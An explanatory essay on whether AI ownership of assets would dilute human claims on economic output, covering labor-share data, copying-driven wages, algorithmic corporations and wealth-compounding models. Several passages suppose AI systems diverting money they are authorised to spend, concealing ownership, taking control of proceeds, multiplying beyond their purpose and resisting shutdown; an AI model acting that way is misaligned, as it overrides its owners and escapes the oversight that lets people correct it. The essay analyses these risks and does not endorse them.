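# Whether AI ownership of assets would dilute human claims on economic output

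## What would it mean for AI systems to own assets?

People hold nearly every claim on what the world's economies produce, either directly or through firms and governments. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a growing amount of the work, but they are property, and the money they bring in belongs to someone else. Some economists, lawyers and philosophers have begun to ask what would happen if an AI system could earn wages, save them, buy assets and reinvest the income for its own purposes. One worry is dilution, a term from company finance. A shareholder who owns a tenth of a firm owns a smaller fraction once the firm issues new shares to somebody else. The old shareholder is not necessarily worse off, since the newcomer's money may make the whole firm more valuable. It is less clear whether people would fare as well in an economy with AI owners.

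### Wages, ownership and transfers

A claim on output is an entitlement to part of what an economy produces. People get such claims by working for wages, by owning things that yield income (shares, land, buildings, bonds), or by receiving transfers such as public pensions and unemployment benefits. Transfers depend on the other two because governments fund them largely by taxing wages and income from ownership. Labor income is the largest of these claims in the United States, as Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr pointed out in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026).

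Economists divide economic output into a labor share and a capital share. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the labor share as the compensation a sector pays its workers divided by the sector's output (*Business Sector*, 2026). The capital share is roughly the remainder, which goes to owners.

The American labor share has drifted down for decades. It fell from 66.2% of nonfarm business income in late 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026), then to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Measured instead as a share of the whole economy's income, workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which that share was below half (Main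 Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). Corporate profits meanwhile reached a record share (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026).

The income that moved from wages to profits went to firms that people own, so none of this is dilution by AI owners. The labor share had already fallen to between 54% and 57% for most of the period since 2010, and as late as July 2026 Barr saw little evidence that AI was displacing jobs across the economy. The split of income between workers and owners can therefore shift a long way without AI owning anything.

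AI could push the shift much further, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) sets out when it would. In the paper's model, an economy produces output by combining physical capital (buildings and machines, including computers and robots) with cognitive work by people or AI. If AI stays a tool that needs a person to use it, human thinking remains the scarce input, and workers keep a stable share of income however good the tool becomes. In the long run, the same holds if AI takes over some essential tasks but not others, because workers move into the remaining tasks and the price of those tasks rises.

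The outcome changes if AI can do every essential task. Human work is then optional, AI keeps improving, and the labor share tends to zero. In the model, the share that labor loses goes to hardware rather than AI software in the long run. Software can spread almost at once across all existing hardware, so hardware becomes the bottleneck and the capital share tends to one. People's claims on output would then depend on who owns the hardware, and somebody who owns no capital and receives no transfers would have almost no claim. This result depends heavily on the assumption that no essential task stays out of AI's reach. The model also leaves wages, prices and market power largely unspecified, so it indicates the direction of these changes but not their timing.

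### Who keeps the income

Discussions of "AI wealth" often fail to distinguish between situations that have very different consequences. For example, a data center might earn $10 million a year, after costs, by selling the work of AI systems.

Ordinarily, people own the AI. A company holds the machines and the software, and the $10 million profit belongs to its shareholders. Like any other equipment, the AI has no claim on that profit, however capable it is.

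The shareholders could have an AI system manage the business for them, setting prices, ordering equipment and deciding how much to reinvest. Milder versions of this have existed for years. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, gives the example of the investment firm Vanguard, which uses algorithms to construct portfolios for its customers. An AI manager might have enormous influence over the $10 million, but the owners could still pay themselves a dividend, sell the business or replace the manager.

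If the AI system can instead keep the $10 million and spend it on its own goals, perhaps on more computing power for itself, the data center is an AI-owned asset. This is true whether a statute allows it, a person acts as a front for the system, or the system conceals it. AI ownership dilutes human claims only in this case.

The line between managing assets and owning them is less clear than legal title suggests. Shareholders who can neither withdraw money from a firm nor dismiss its AI manager own it in little more than name. A workable test is whether some person can still take the money out and spend it. Growiec and colleagues draw the line by who administers the proceeds. They assume that human-owned companies do so at first, but allow that AI systems may later do it themselves, perhaps because managers under pressure to win market share gave them the authority or because the systems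 took it.

### Concentration among people

If a single family owned every data center, humans would still hold 100% of wealth, but nearly everyone else might have no claim on what the machines produced. This concentration of ownership is a different problem from dilution by AI, and it is already well advanced. According to figures Barr cites, the bottom half of American households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth and the top tenth hold 59%. Growiec and colleagues measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States they report 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Wealth is more unequal than income because each person has only one brain to put to work but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children.

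A shift in income from wages to ownership would hurt many people even if AI systems owned nothing. Goldman Sachs already sees something like this happening. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*, reported the bank's view that most Americans own too little capital to benefit.

The concentration of wealth among people and the dilution of human claims can move in opposite directions. Growiec and colleagues describe a future in which people and AI systems accumulate capital side by side. Inequality among people may then decline again while the human part of the economy shrinks toward zero. A ban on AI ownership would not help a household that owns no shares.

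### A smaller share or a smaller amount

Dilution is a fall in a share, and a share can fall while the amount behind it grows. Say an economy produces 100 units a year and people have a claim on all of them. Some decades later AI systems have a claim on 60% of output. If output has grown to 1,000, people receive 400 units, four times what they had before. If output has only doubled, to 200, they receive 80 and are a fifth poorer. The break-even point is an output of 250, since 40% of 250 is 100. In general, people lose in absolute terms only if their share shrinks by a larger factor than output grows. (This takes prices as given, and AI owners who bid up the price of land or energy would upset the sum.)

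In Ireland, output is much larger than residents' claims on it. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures everything that firms and workers produce in a country, whoever owns the firms. Foreign multinationals dominate the sectors that make up about half of the Irish economy, so GDP is a poor guide to the income of people in Ireland. The country's Central Statistics Office (CSO) therefore also publishes modified gross national income (GNI*), which is meant to exclude the distortions. The CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025* (2026) puts GDP at €602.4 billion and GNI* at €334.0 billion, or 55.4% of GDP.

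Roughly 70% of the €268 billion gap is income that belongs to people abroad, based on the breakdown in the CSO's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*. Going from GDP to ordinary gross national income, which counts what residents earn wherever they earn it, takes off €172 billion, almost exactly the net outflow of multinationals' profits. The modified measure takes off another €96 billion. About €16 billion of this is the income of companies that moved their legal home to Ireland while their shareholders mostly stayed elsewhere. The remaining €80 billion is depreciation, the loss of value on intellectual property and leased aircraft, which is a cost and not anybody's income.

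Ireland's modified gross national income fell from 60% of GDP in 2017 to 55% in 2025, yet it grew by about 41% after inflation. New output can still be divided very unevenly. In 2025 GDP rose by about €40 billion at current prices, while ordinary gross national income rose by less than €2 billion. Most of the additional GDP flowed out of the country, as the CSO had already noted from provisional figures.

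Put AI systems in the place of the foreign shareholders and the arithmetic carries over. Growiec and colleagues build this into their account of a country's income, which, with taxes left out, is

income = (1 − a) × rK + wH + (1 − b) × pA + T

Here rK is income from physical capital, wH is wages for human cognitive work, pA is income from AI services, and T is transfers. The fractions a and b are the shares of the capital and the AI that outsiders own. Residents' income falls as a and b rise, regardless of who the outsiders are. If b reaches one, residents get none of the income from AI services, whether it goes to investors in California or stays with the AI. For inequality among residents, the three economists therefore treat a country that lags behind in technology and a country with autonomous AI owners as the same case.

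The comparison with Ireland works for a single country but not for humanity as a whole. Profits that leave Ireland go to people elsewhere, so total human income doesn't fall. Income that an AI system keeps reaches no person until the system buys something from one. Ireland also keeps the wages and taxes that multinationals pay there, and it is unclear how much of either an economy of AI owners would pay.

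### Where the question came from

The economist Anton Korinek, whose work the Darden School of Business describes, raised an early version of this worry. He proposed that economists stop treating machines purely as objects and model humans and artificial agents as two sets of goal-driven entities that each contribute to the economy and absorb scarce resources. This approach leaves open which set ends up with the resources. Korinek warned that superintelligent machines, or artificially enhanced humans, might command a growing share of them and push ordinary people below subsistence.

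Despite that risk, some people propose property rights for AI, mainly on safety grounds. They argue that an AI system has less reason to fight the people around it if it can pursue its goals lawfully and has something to lose. Another argument is that a system that keeps part of what it earns has a reason to work well and to trade. Others appeal to fairness. Society lets children grow up, take on adult freedoms and use them to become powerful, and these advocates see no good reason to deny the same to an equally sophisticated mind because it runs on silicon.

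In 2024, legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argued on safety grounds for giving AI systems property rights. A reader immediately asked, if people gave sufficiently capable AI systems these rights, "won't they pretty soon and pretty inevitably own all of the property?"

One of the two conceded in reply that there were no guarantees and that people might end up with nothing to offer in trade, but argued that trade could stay worthwhile for much longer than most people assume. Even a system that is better than humans at everything has limited computing power, and may prefer to pay people to do the jobs it values least. AI systems might come to hold almost all property, this person added, and people could still be immensely wealthy by present standards, much as South Koreans grew rich by trading with a richer United States. The reader was not persuaded, objecting that a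 trading partner's population grows slowly, whereas a factory can produce new AI workers on demand, each cheaper than the last, until no task is worth paying a human to do.

AI systems may never have anything to invest, because people begin with all the wealth and competition among AI workers could drive their pay down to the cost of running them.

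## How could an AI system come to have savings of its own?

The money that AI agents spend today belongs to other people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes OpenAI's first agent, Operator, released in January 2025, which uses a web browser as a person does, by typing, clicking and scrolling. An agent that can do this can also shop through whatever accounts its user is signed in to. The user pays for, and owns, whatever the agent buys. Hadfield and Koh also give the example of telling an agent to turn a $100,000 investment into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. If the agent succeeded, the whole $1 million would belong to the person who put up the $100,000.

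An AI system can dilute human claims only if it first receives income that it keeps. It might earn more than it costs to run, somebody might give or promise it money, or it might take money from its owners. Wages are the most obvious source, but there is a strong argument that they would leave the system nothing to save.

### Copying and the wage

In his book *The Age of Em*, economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines that the first cheap AI with human abilities will consist of "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. An em has a person's habits and desires, so it would presumably save if it could. But few ems could save, because anyone with spare hardware can copy an em that is willing to work, and competition from the copies pushes wages down to about the cost of running one.

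Suppose an AI system does work that earns $10 an hour, and each copy costs $2 an hour to run. The first copies each make a profit of $8 an hour, but as long as pay is above $2, somebody can profit by starting another copy. Say 1,000 copies are working at first, and every further 1,000 lowers pay by $1 an hour. With 5,000 copies, pay is $6 and each copy makes a profit of $4. With 9,000, pay is $2 and nobody has a reason to start another. A copy that asks for $3 loses the job to an identical copy that accepts $2.

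Human wages rarely behave like this today because it takes about twenty years to raise a worker. Hanson calls the em outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The best em is as easy to copy as a mediocre one, so most of the extra pay for ability disappears, although pay still varies to cover the cost of learning particular tasks. In the passage of his book that Econlib reprinted, Hanson bases the fall in wages on two assumptions. Enough ems must be willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and they must not have organized to avoid competing with each other. Today's AI systems meet the first assumption more easily than ems would, because the company that holds the software can start a copy without the system's agreement.

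Philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly in a world with little regulation and strong property rights. Human labor then earns roughly what the substitutes cost, and capital, which includes the AI systems, earns all the income. On this account, an AI worker is part of somebody's capital and receives no wage.

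It might not matter much if it did. *Superintelligence 18* reports Bostrom's suggestion that AI minds might live much like slaves without literally being slaves, and that selection might favor minds that like living that way. One reader doubted that employers would bother to select workers who donate their earnings, because workers near subsistence have little to donate. Hanson expects low em wages to remove most of the profit from owning slaves. In the worked case, competition eliminates the $8 margin whether the copy works for itself or for an owner.

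Hanson's statements vary on how close pay would get to running cost. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, wages "barely cover the cost for an em to exist". In the summary of his book, *The Age of Em*, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, which would allow pay of up to $8 an hour if hardware cost $2. A reader on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, cited the book as putting wages at about double the hardware cost and objected that Hanson's own principles imply no gap at all. In a 2016 review, also titled *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%.

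The gap between pay and running cost greatly affects dilution. If AI wages make up half of an economy's output and AI workers save everything above running cost, they save about 0.5% of output a year when pay is 1% above running cost, and about 17% when it is 50% above. These figures are ceilings, because some of the gap would go on training and idle time. The objection rules out AI savings only if pay settles almost exactly at running cost, and Hanson's range allows for higher pay. Even a small surplus could matter, depending on how fast it grows once invested.

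### Who would keep a surplus?

The most direct way to restore a surplus is to limit copying. In the worked case, 5,000 copies would together earn $20,000 an hour above their running cost, but competition among 9,000 copies would reduce that surplus to zero. AI workers would gain a lot by agreeing to restrict their numbers, though each could gain a little more by breaking the agreement. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could hold copying down but would need a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage.

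A developer acting alone can limit copying of its own model by keeping the weights secret (the weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model). But the developer then decides how many copies to run and what to charge, and it keeps any income above the cost of running them. To bargain for a share of that income, the AI system would need something like a veto over its own copying.

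Scarce chips also keep pay up. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, argues that people who expect free copying to push pay to zero are looking at the wrong market. Copying the software costs almost nothing, but every copy needs chips, electricity and a building, and the supply of those is limited. Zhu derives a ceiling on the human wage for tasks where AI agents can fully replace people:

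W ≤ λ × k × r

Here r is the hourly rent for a chip, k is the number of chip-hours needed for an hour of the agent's work, and λ is the number of agent-hours needed to match one human hour. At 2024–2025 prices, Zhu puts r at $2 and k at one for a frontier model, so a person who is as productive as the agent (λ = 1) can charge at most $2 an hour. If the chip rent rises to $5, so does the most that person can charge.

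That helps the human worker, but it gives the AI worker nothing to save. Suppose the world has only enough chips for 5,000 copies in the worked case. Pay stays at $6, but people who want to run a copy must now bid against each other for chip time, which raises the cost of running one to $6. The extra $4 goes to whoever owns the chips. An AI system that owned its chips would keep the $4, but it would have needed savings to buy them. Chip scarcity can therefore add to an AI system's existing savings, but it is a poor way for one to start saving.

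Other scarce inputs raise the same problem. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* suggests that physical capital may be the bottleneck in the short run and land and energy in the long run. People own nearly all of these today and would collect the rent.

Differences in skill help the AI system only slightly more. Zhu separates the rent on chips from the rent on model weights, which cost nothing to copy but which the owner can license at a markup. If a model is far better than its rivals, the company that controls the weights can charge a high price for it and keep the markup. Perhaps an agent could build up something that copying doesn't reproduce, such as clients' trust after years of good work, since a copy would have the same abilities but not the same record. But the agent could turn that trust into income only if it were free to take its clients elsewhere.

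A legal minimum wage could in principle let AI systems save, but only if they also had a right to keep their pay. At $5 an hour, employers in the worked case would use 6,000 copies, and each would have $3 an hour left after costs. Without a right to keep that money, the copies could be made to hand some of it back to employers, because there would be far more willing copies than jobs. If a company owned the copies, the law would only raise the company's income.

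### Repaying the cost of training

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, would grant AI systems property rights, mainly to give them a stake in the legal order. A developer could no longer just take what its models earn. It would have to persuade them to hand over part of their wages to cover the cost of training and running them. Assadi counts this as a benefit because only an aligned AI, one whose goals fit what its developer intended, would choose to give its creator money, so developers would have a commercial reason to get alignment right.

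How much an AI system could save after remitting money to its developer depends on its pay. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and its copies work 100 million hours in total, so the developer needs $1 an hour to break even. A copy paid $10 an hour covers its $2 running cost, remits $1 and keeps $7. If copies are paid only $2 an hour, they have nothing to remit and the developer loses the $100 million. Developers who expected such low pay would not train the model, or would restrict copying until pay reached about $3, which leaves a copy no savings after it remits the full $1.

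Developers would also have reason to go beyond cost recovery. A developer would rather build a model that gladly remits everything above its running cost than one that remits $1 an hour. If developers succeed, their models would keep very little even when pay is high, and savings would collect mostly with AI systems that turned out differently from what their developers wanted. Assadi's own example of a misaligned AI with property rights is a system that cares only about paperclips, and that would work, invest and use its money to buy them. The incentive Assadi describes seems real, but so does this selection effect, which would concentrate savings among the least reassuring AI systems.

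### Promises, gifts and diverted money

Competition from copies does not eliminate money that an AI system receives for reasons other than its work. For example, a developer might promise to pay a model for cooperating, such as by reporting its goals honestly. Anthropic made a related promise in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown pose a safety risk. This commitment may matter to a model that has goals, but it does not give the model any assets.

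An AI system could also receive gifts. Somebody fond of a chatbot might well leave it money, though such sums would probably be small. A regular grant to every new AI system would have a larger effect. Bostrom's chapter considers minds that receive resources from a common pool when someone creates them. The kinds that copy themselves most then multiply until resources run short, so such a grant would pay for more AI systems without making any of them rich. The chapter adds that this need not happen if each parent has to provide for its own copies.

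The source that worries people most is diversion, in which an agent with authority to spend uses it for purposes nobody gave it, such as renting computing power for a project of its own. In an earlier version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme case, a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than they should, and buyers cannot perfectly distinguish them from sound ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants spread until all economic activity consists of machines making machines and human consumption falls to zero.

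The machines in that model need no legal title and no wage above running cost, so the copying objection does not apply to it. In practice, however, owners audit their accounts and switch off equipment that wastes money, and the extreme result follows only if their checks keep failing.

### Where could an AI system keep its money?

AI systems cannot currently own assets in their own names, so another party would have to hold any savings for them. The simplest arrangement is a human nominee who opens the account, owns it on paper and spends as the AI system directs. No court would enforce those directions, so the system would have to rely on the nominee's loyalty or on some leverage over the nominee.

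Companies offer more permanence. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, but limited liability companies (LLCs) have looser rules, and many American states do not require them to disclose their owners. Legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software can control an LLC through the private agreement that governs it. A founder could write an agreement that binds the company to the software's decisions and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Lawyers dispute whether the company would survive the founder's exit. Wyoming and Tennessee have moved partway toward this arrangement by recognizing decentralized autonomous organizations, which may govern themselves through "a consensus algorithm" instead of human managers.

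A cryptocurrency wallet does not have to belong to a legal person. Signing a transfer requires only the wallet's private key, a secret number that software can store as well as a person can. Buying things is harder, because an AI system with no legal standing cannot sue a data center that takes its payment and delivers nothing, and a cautious seller may prefer customers it can sue.

Hadfield and Koh see two ways to make AI agents legally accountable. Lawmakers could require each agent to be registered to a person or organization responsible for its actions, or they could make the agent a legal person, as corporations are. The second option would require agents to have assets in their own names, so that courts could seize those assets to pay damages. Lawmakers might therefore allow AI ownership to protect accident victims, even if they had no wish to enrich AI systems.

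*Property/Personhood and AI* (2024), a chapter in a law volume, rejects the comparison between AI systems and corporations as superficial. Corporations have good reason to keep their assets separate from their owners' assets. The chapter argues that this reasoning does not apply to AI systems, where the separation could encourage people to take risks at others' expense.

### The A-corp

Goldstein and Salib argued for AI property rights in 2024, and *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a compromise. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a company that people own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, and a public registry records its owner. The owner gives a cryptographic key to an AI manager, and the law treats whatever the manager signs with it as the company's act. The manager can pass on narrower powers,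 such as permission for one copy to make purchases of up to $100.

The A-corp is meant to make liability enforceable. After an accident, a court may be unable to work out which of seventeen short-lived copies was responsible, but it can still take the A-corp's assets. An AI manager that needs those assets for its own goals therefore has a reason to prevent accidents.

Legally, an A-corp's assets belong to people. The human owner can take out everything as dividends and close the company, and the three authors accept that an owner whose aims differ from the AI manager's might do so. They also think the owner of a successful A-corp might rationally pay the manager a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. Lower-ranking AI systems could receive the same kind of pay, since they would have no legal identity and so could not hold money themselves.

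Such a salary could persist despite the competition that drives down ordinary wages. For example, an A-corp might have $1 million in assets and a manager that costs $2 an hour to run. Paying the manager an extra $1 an hour, around the clock, would cost the owner $8,760 a year. If the extra pay makes the manager careful enough to cut the yearly risk of losing everything by one percentage point, it saves the owner an average of $10,000 a year. Replacing the manager with an identical copy that gets no salary would bring the risk back. An owner could avoid paying a salary by finding a manager that is careful without one, so the case for salaries is strongest while developers cannot reliably build such a manager.

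An AI system that is allowed to spend money would have savings of its own if a contract let it carry the money forward and invest it beyond the owner's reach. The money would then be an AI-owned asset, even though the registry would still list the same owner. An allowance that expires every month, or that the owner can cancel at will, is not savings.

Arbel and colleagues expect successful A-corps to accumulate resources, and they concede that AI systems might control a large share of the economy. They reply that the income from automation might otherwise go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the proceeds, perhaps reducing output less than taxes on people do, because AI systems may have no clear equivalent of leisure to choose over work. Voters could also bar AI systems from critical sectors or tie an A-corp's permitted size to its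 record. Their reply addresses inequality among people better than it addresses dilution, because it lets assets build up under AI control first and relies on human voters still being able to tax them afterwards.

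## How fast would the AI share of wealth grow?

The first AI savings, whether from wages, gifts or an A-corp salary, would be tiny compared with what people own. They could dilute human claims only by compounding, with AI owners reinvesting their income until their assets had outgrown everyone else's. How long that takes depends on how much faster AI-owned wealth grows than human-owned wealth. Fast growth in the whole economy does not by itself change anyone's share.

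### The share equation

Call AI-owned wealth A and human-owned wealth H, so that the AI share of all wealth is s = A/(A + H). If A grows at the rate gA and H at the rate gH, the ratio A/H grows at gA − gH. Rewriting this in terms of the share gives

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(gA − gH)

If AI and human wealth grow at the same rate, the AI share stays constant. AI systems that own 1% of wealth today will still own 1% in ten years, whether both sides grow by 2% a year or by 30%. If AI wealth grows faster, its share s follows an S-shaped curve. The share rises slowly when either side owns nearly everything and fastest when each owns half, because its rate of change is proportional to s(1 − s).

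Suppose AI systems own 1% of wealth and their wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than people's. At first the AI share rises by only about 0.05 points a year, and it takes 48 years to reach 10%. It then needs just 44 more to reach 50%, so parity comes after about 92 years. If the gap is 20 points, parity comes after about 23 years. (The time to parity is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, divided by the gap.)

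These two futures would feel very different to the people in them. If human wealth grows by 5% a year, at parity it will be about 99 times its starting level in the slow case, but only about 3 times in the fast case.

The starting share matters less than the gap. If AI systems start with 0.1% of wealth instead of 1%, the time to parity rises from 92 years to 138 with a 5-point gap, and from 23 years to 35 with a 20-point gap. These figures and the worked examples below are illustrations, because no one has measured the rates. Holding the gap steady for a century is also a strong assumption.

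Each side's growth rate has the same parts:

g = r + w − c

Here r is the return on assets, w is labor income after running costs, and c is spending, with w and c measured as fractions of the owner's wealth. An AI's wealth can therefore grow faster than a person's if the AI earns a higher return, earns more from work or spends less.

A gap might not open. Growiec and colleagues expect people's holdings to grow in proportion to one another unless governments step in, so average holdings would rise and inequality among people would stay the same. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, economist Philip Trammell writes that after full automation, this would require everyone to face the same tax rate, suffer no shocks to their wealth, save at the same rate and earn the same return. Inequality would then settle at a very high level instead of growing forever. Trammell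 doubts that saving rates and returns would be equal.

### Higher returns

AI systems that invest better than people may not earn much more on their money than human owners do, because people can hire AI systems to invest for them. Trammell expects that everyone with a given budget for investment advice will eventually get the best AI advice that budget can buy. If an AI investor can earn 12% for itself, a copy can earn nearly 12% for a pension fund, and competition between copies, which also holds down AI wages, should keep the fee low.

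Large investors also have advantages over small ones, which would favor people at first. AI owners would start out as small investors, while humans own the big endowments and family fortunes that get the best terms today. Large investors can spread the fixed cost of research over more money and buy into private firms that are closed to small savers. According to Trammell, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and he expects the trend to continue as technology that outsiders find hard to assess makes up more of a firm's value.

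An early AI investor might still know something that nobody else does, but the value of that advantage depends on how long it lasts. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) sets the standard deviation of returns between households at about 5 percentage points, based on earlier research, and carries over 92% of a household's advantage from one year to the next. If an AI owner's 5-point lead faded at that pace, it would ultimately multiply the ratio of the owner's wealth to human wealth by only about 1.9. AI systems that started with 1% of wealth would finish with less than 2%, and would reach parity with humans only if something kept renewing their lead.

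Differences in attitudes to risk could make some investors' wealth grow faster than others'. Suppose an investor can bet any part of their wealth once a year, at even odds, on an event with a 60% chance of happening. Staking 20% each time makes their wealth grow by about 2% a year in the long run. Staking 10% gives about 1.5%, and staking half shrinks their wealth by more than 3% a year because the gains don't make up for the losses. The 20% stake follows the Kelly rule, a formula for the bet size that maximizes long-run growth. Trammell points out that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, almost all wealth ends up with people who invest roughly this way.

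Many people would rather not maximize long-run growth. A retired couple, for example, may sensibly prefer a steady income, and a good AI adviser will respect that. An AI that owns assets and needs no retirement income might follow the Kelly rule more closely. In the betting example, though, staking 20% instead of 10% raises growth by only half a percentage point a year. At that rate, an AI share of 1% would take about 900 years to equal the human share.

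### Labor income

The money an AI system saves from its pay adds a lot to the growth rate of its wealth at the beginning, when that wealth is small, but very little once it is large.

This example again assumes that AI wages make up half of output and that AI workers save everything above running cost. It also assumes that total wealth is worth five years' output, that AI workers and people earn the same return and reinvest all of it, and that people save nothing from wages. If AI wages are 1% above running cost, AI workers' savings from wages come to about 0.1% of total wealth a year. Starting from nothing, they own 1% of all wealth after ten years but need almost 700 years to own half. If wages are 50% above running cost, AI workers own 28% after ten years and half after 21.

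People's savings from wages hold down the AI share of wealth. If people and AI systems have the same returns and spending rates, the AI share of wealth drifts toward the AI share of total savings from wages. For example, if people save $3 from their wages for every $1 that AI workers save from theirs, the AI share levels off at 25%.

In today's economy, an AI system that owned assets but earned no wages would hold a shrinking share of the world's wealth. AI researcher Paul Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014) makes this argument about any owner of capital. Most output goes to wages, so someone with 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of world output. Unless they also capture a similar share of wages, their influence decays as new human savings dilute their share of capital.

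Full automation would remove this protection. Young people now build wealth mainly by saving from their pay, and Trammell expects that they will no longer be able to do so once capital earns nearly all income. Competition from copies may also keep an AI's pay close to the cost of running it. If neither humans nor AIs can save much from their pay, growth in the AI share of wealth would depend on each group's investment returns and spending.

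### Lower spending

People spend money on food and much else, while an AI system that lived off its assets would have to pay for its own computing but might want little else for a long time. In an extreme case, both sides earn the same return, neither has labor income, people spend 3% of their wealth a year, and AI owners spend nothing. AI owners who start with 1% of all wealth would then hold half of it after about 153 years. If the return is 5%, human wealth would have grown to about 21 times its starting level by then.

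That calculation holds spending fixed at 3% of wealth. People may instead spend a fixed share of their income, in which case higher returns would widen the gap. At a 5% return, spending 3% of wealth means spending 60% of income. If returns rose to 30% and people still spent 60% of their income, they would spend 18% of their wealth a year, and parity would come after about 26 years. Trammell thinks returns in a fully automated economy would probably be many times higher than 5%, which makes this version more worrying.

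In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient households would end up owning all the capital. More patient owners have a lower discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future benefits compared with present ones. Owners save when the return on capital is above their discount rate and sell assets when it is below. If AI owners discount the future at 1% a year and people at 3%, both save while capital earns 5%. As capital accumulates, its return falls. At a 2% return, people sell assets and AI owners buy them. This continues until the return reaches 1% and the AI owners hold everything.

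Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of the conjecture for households that cannot borrow against future wages. In the long run, the less patient households own nothing and live on their wages. That is tolerable in Becker's model, but these households would have little to live on in an economy where human work pays almost nothing.

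The return may not fall at all if machines can build more machines without running short of labor. Hayashi explains that when the return stays constant, households with a discount rate below it generally accumulate wealth without limit, while those with a higher discount rate see their wealth shrink toward zero or toward what they need to subsist. People who discount at 3% when the return is 5% therefore get richer, even though the wealth of more patient AI owners grows faster.

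Ramsey's result does not hold in every model. In Garleanu and Panageas's model, people die, and members of each new generation start with the same endowments whatever their preferences, so no type of owner ever dominates. AI owners might not fit this model, since software need not die. In Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (2025), newcomers keep arriving without any wealth. The economy can settle either with the most patient owners holding everything or with less patient owners keeping some capital. Public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move it from the first outcome to the second.

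Patience is also not the only trait that markets reward. In Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, an owner's survival depends entirely on patience and on the accuracy of their beliefs, provided that markets are complete (there is an asset to trade for every possible event). The two traits combine into a single score. In Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, an owner's survival index is

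log β − I

The discount factor β is the weight an owner puts on next year compared with this one, and *I* measures how far the owner's beliefs are from the true probabilities. If an owner's index is below the highest in the market, their consumption eventually falls toward zero.

In the betting example, people who think the event has a 50% chance, when it really has a 60% chance, see no reason to bet at even odds. Their wealth therefore grows about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than an accurate rival's. If they also spend 3% of their wealth a year while the rival spends nothing, the gap widens to about 5 points, and a rival that starts with 1% of their combined wealth would hold half of it in roughly 90 years. Human owners could avoid mistaken beliefs by relying on good AI forecasts, but the gap from spending would remain.

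The theorem requires complete markets and an economy whose total output stays within fixed bounds. Real markets are incomplete, and in incomplete markets the better-informed side can lose. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how this can happen when some traders are wildly optimistic and bid up asset prices. Well-informed traders may sensibly respond by consuming more now and saving less, and their share of wealth then shrinks toward zero while the optimists survive.

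An economy transformed by AI would hardly stay within fixed bounds either. In a growing economy, survival also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as an owner gets richer, because people who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today. By Blume and Easley's formula, AI owners who discount the future at 3% could outgrow people who discount it at 1% if extra consumption lost its value half as fast for the AI owners and the economy grew by more than 2% a year. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible, like the one Assadi imagines, values each additional paperclip as much as the last. The AI owners who gain most from fast growth might therefore be those with simple, insatiable goals, even if they are not especially patient.

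### Would patient owners be AI systems?

Christiano extends the argument from people and machines to the values that resources serve. Those whose values mostly concern the future will invest instead of consuming. Their share of the world's resources grows until very patient investors control almost everything, after which the distribution hardly changes. In this simple model, a windfall of 1% of the world's resources could mean owning 1% of them for a very long time.

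Nothing like this has happened so far. Christiano thinks this is mostly because people are the most valuable resource and nobody can control the next generation, who grow up with values of their own. Wages go to workers instead of capital owners, governments tax or confiscate large fortunes, and owners die and leave their money to managers who want slightly different things.

Machine intelligence could reverse each of these. Owners could eventually choose the values of the machines they build and would collect the machines' earnings. Machines might win enough political representation to resist redistribution. An AI manager could share its predecessor's values exactly and never retire. Christiano finds the argument "plausible though very far from certain", and worries that influence might shift to machines with alien values during the transition and stay with them.

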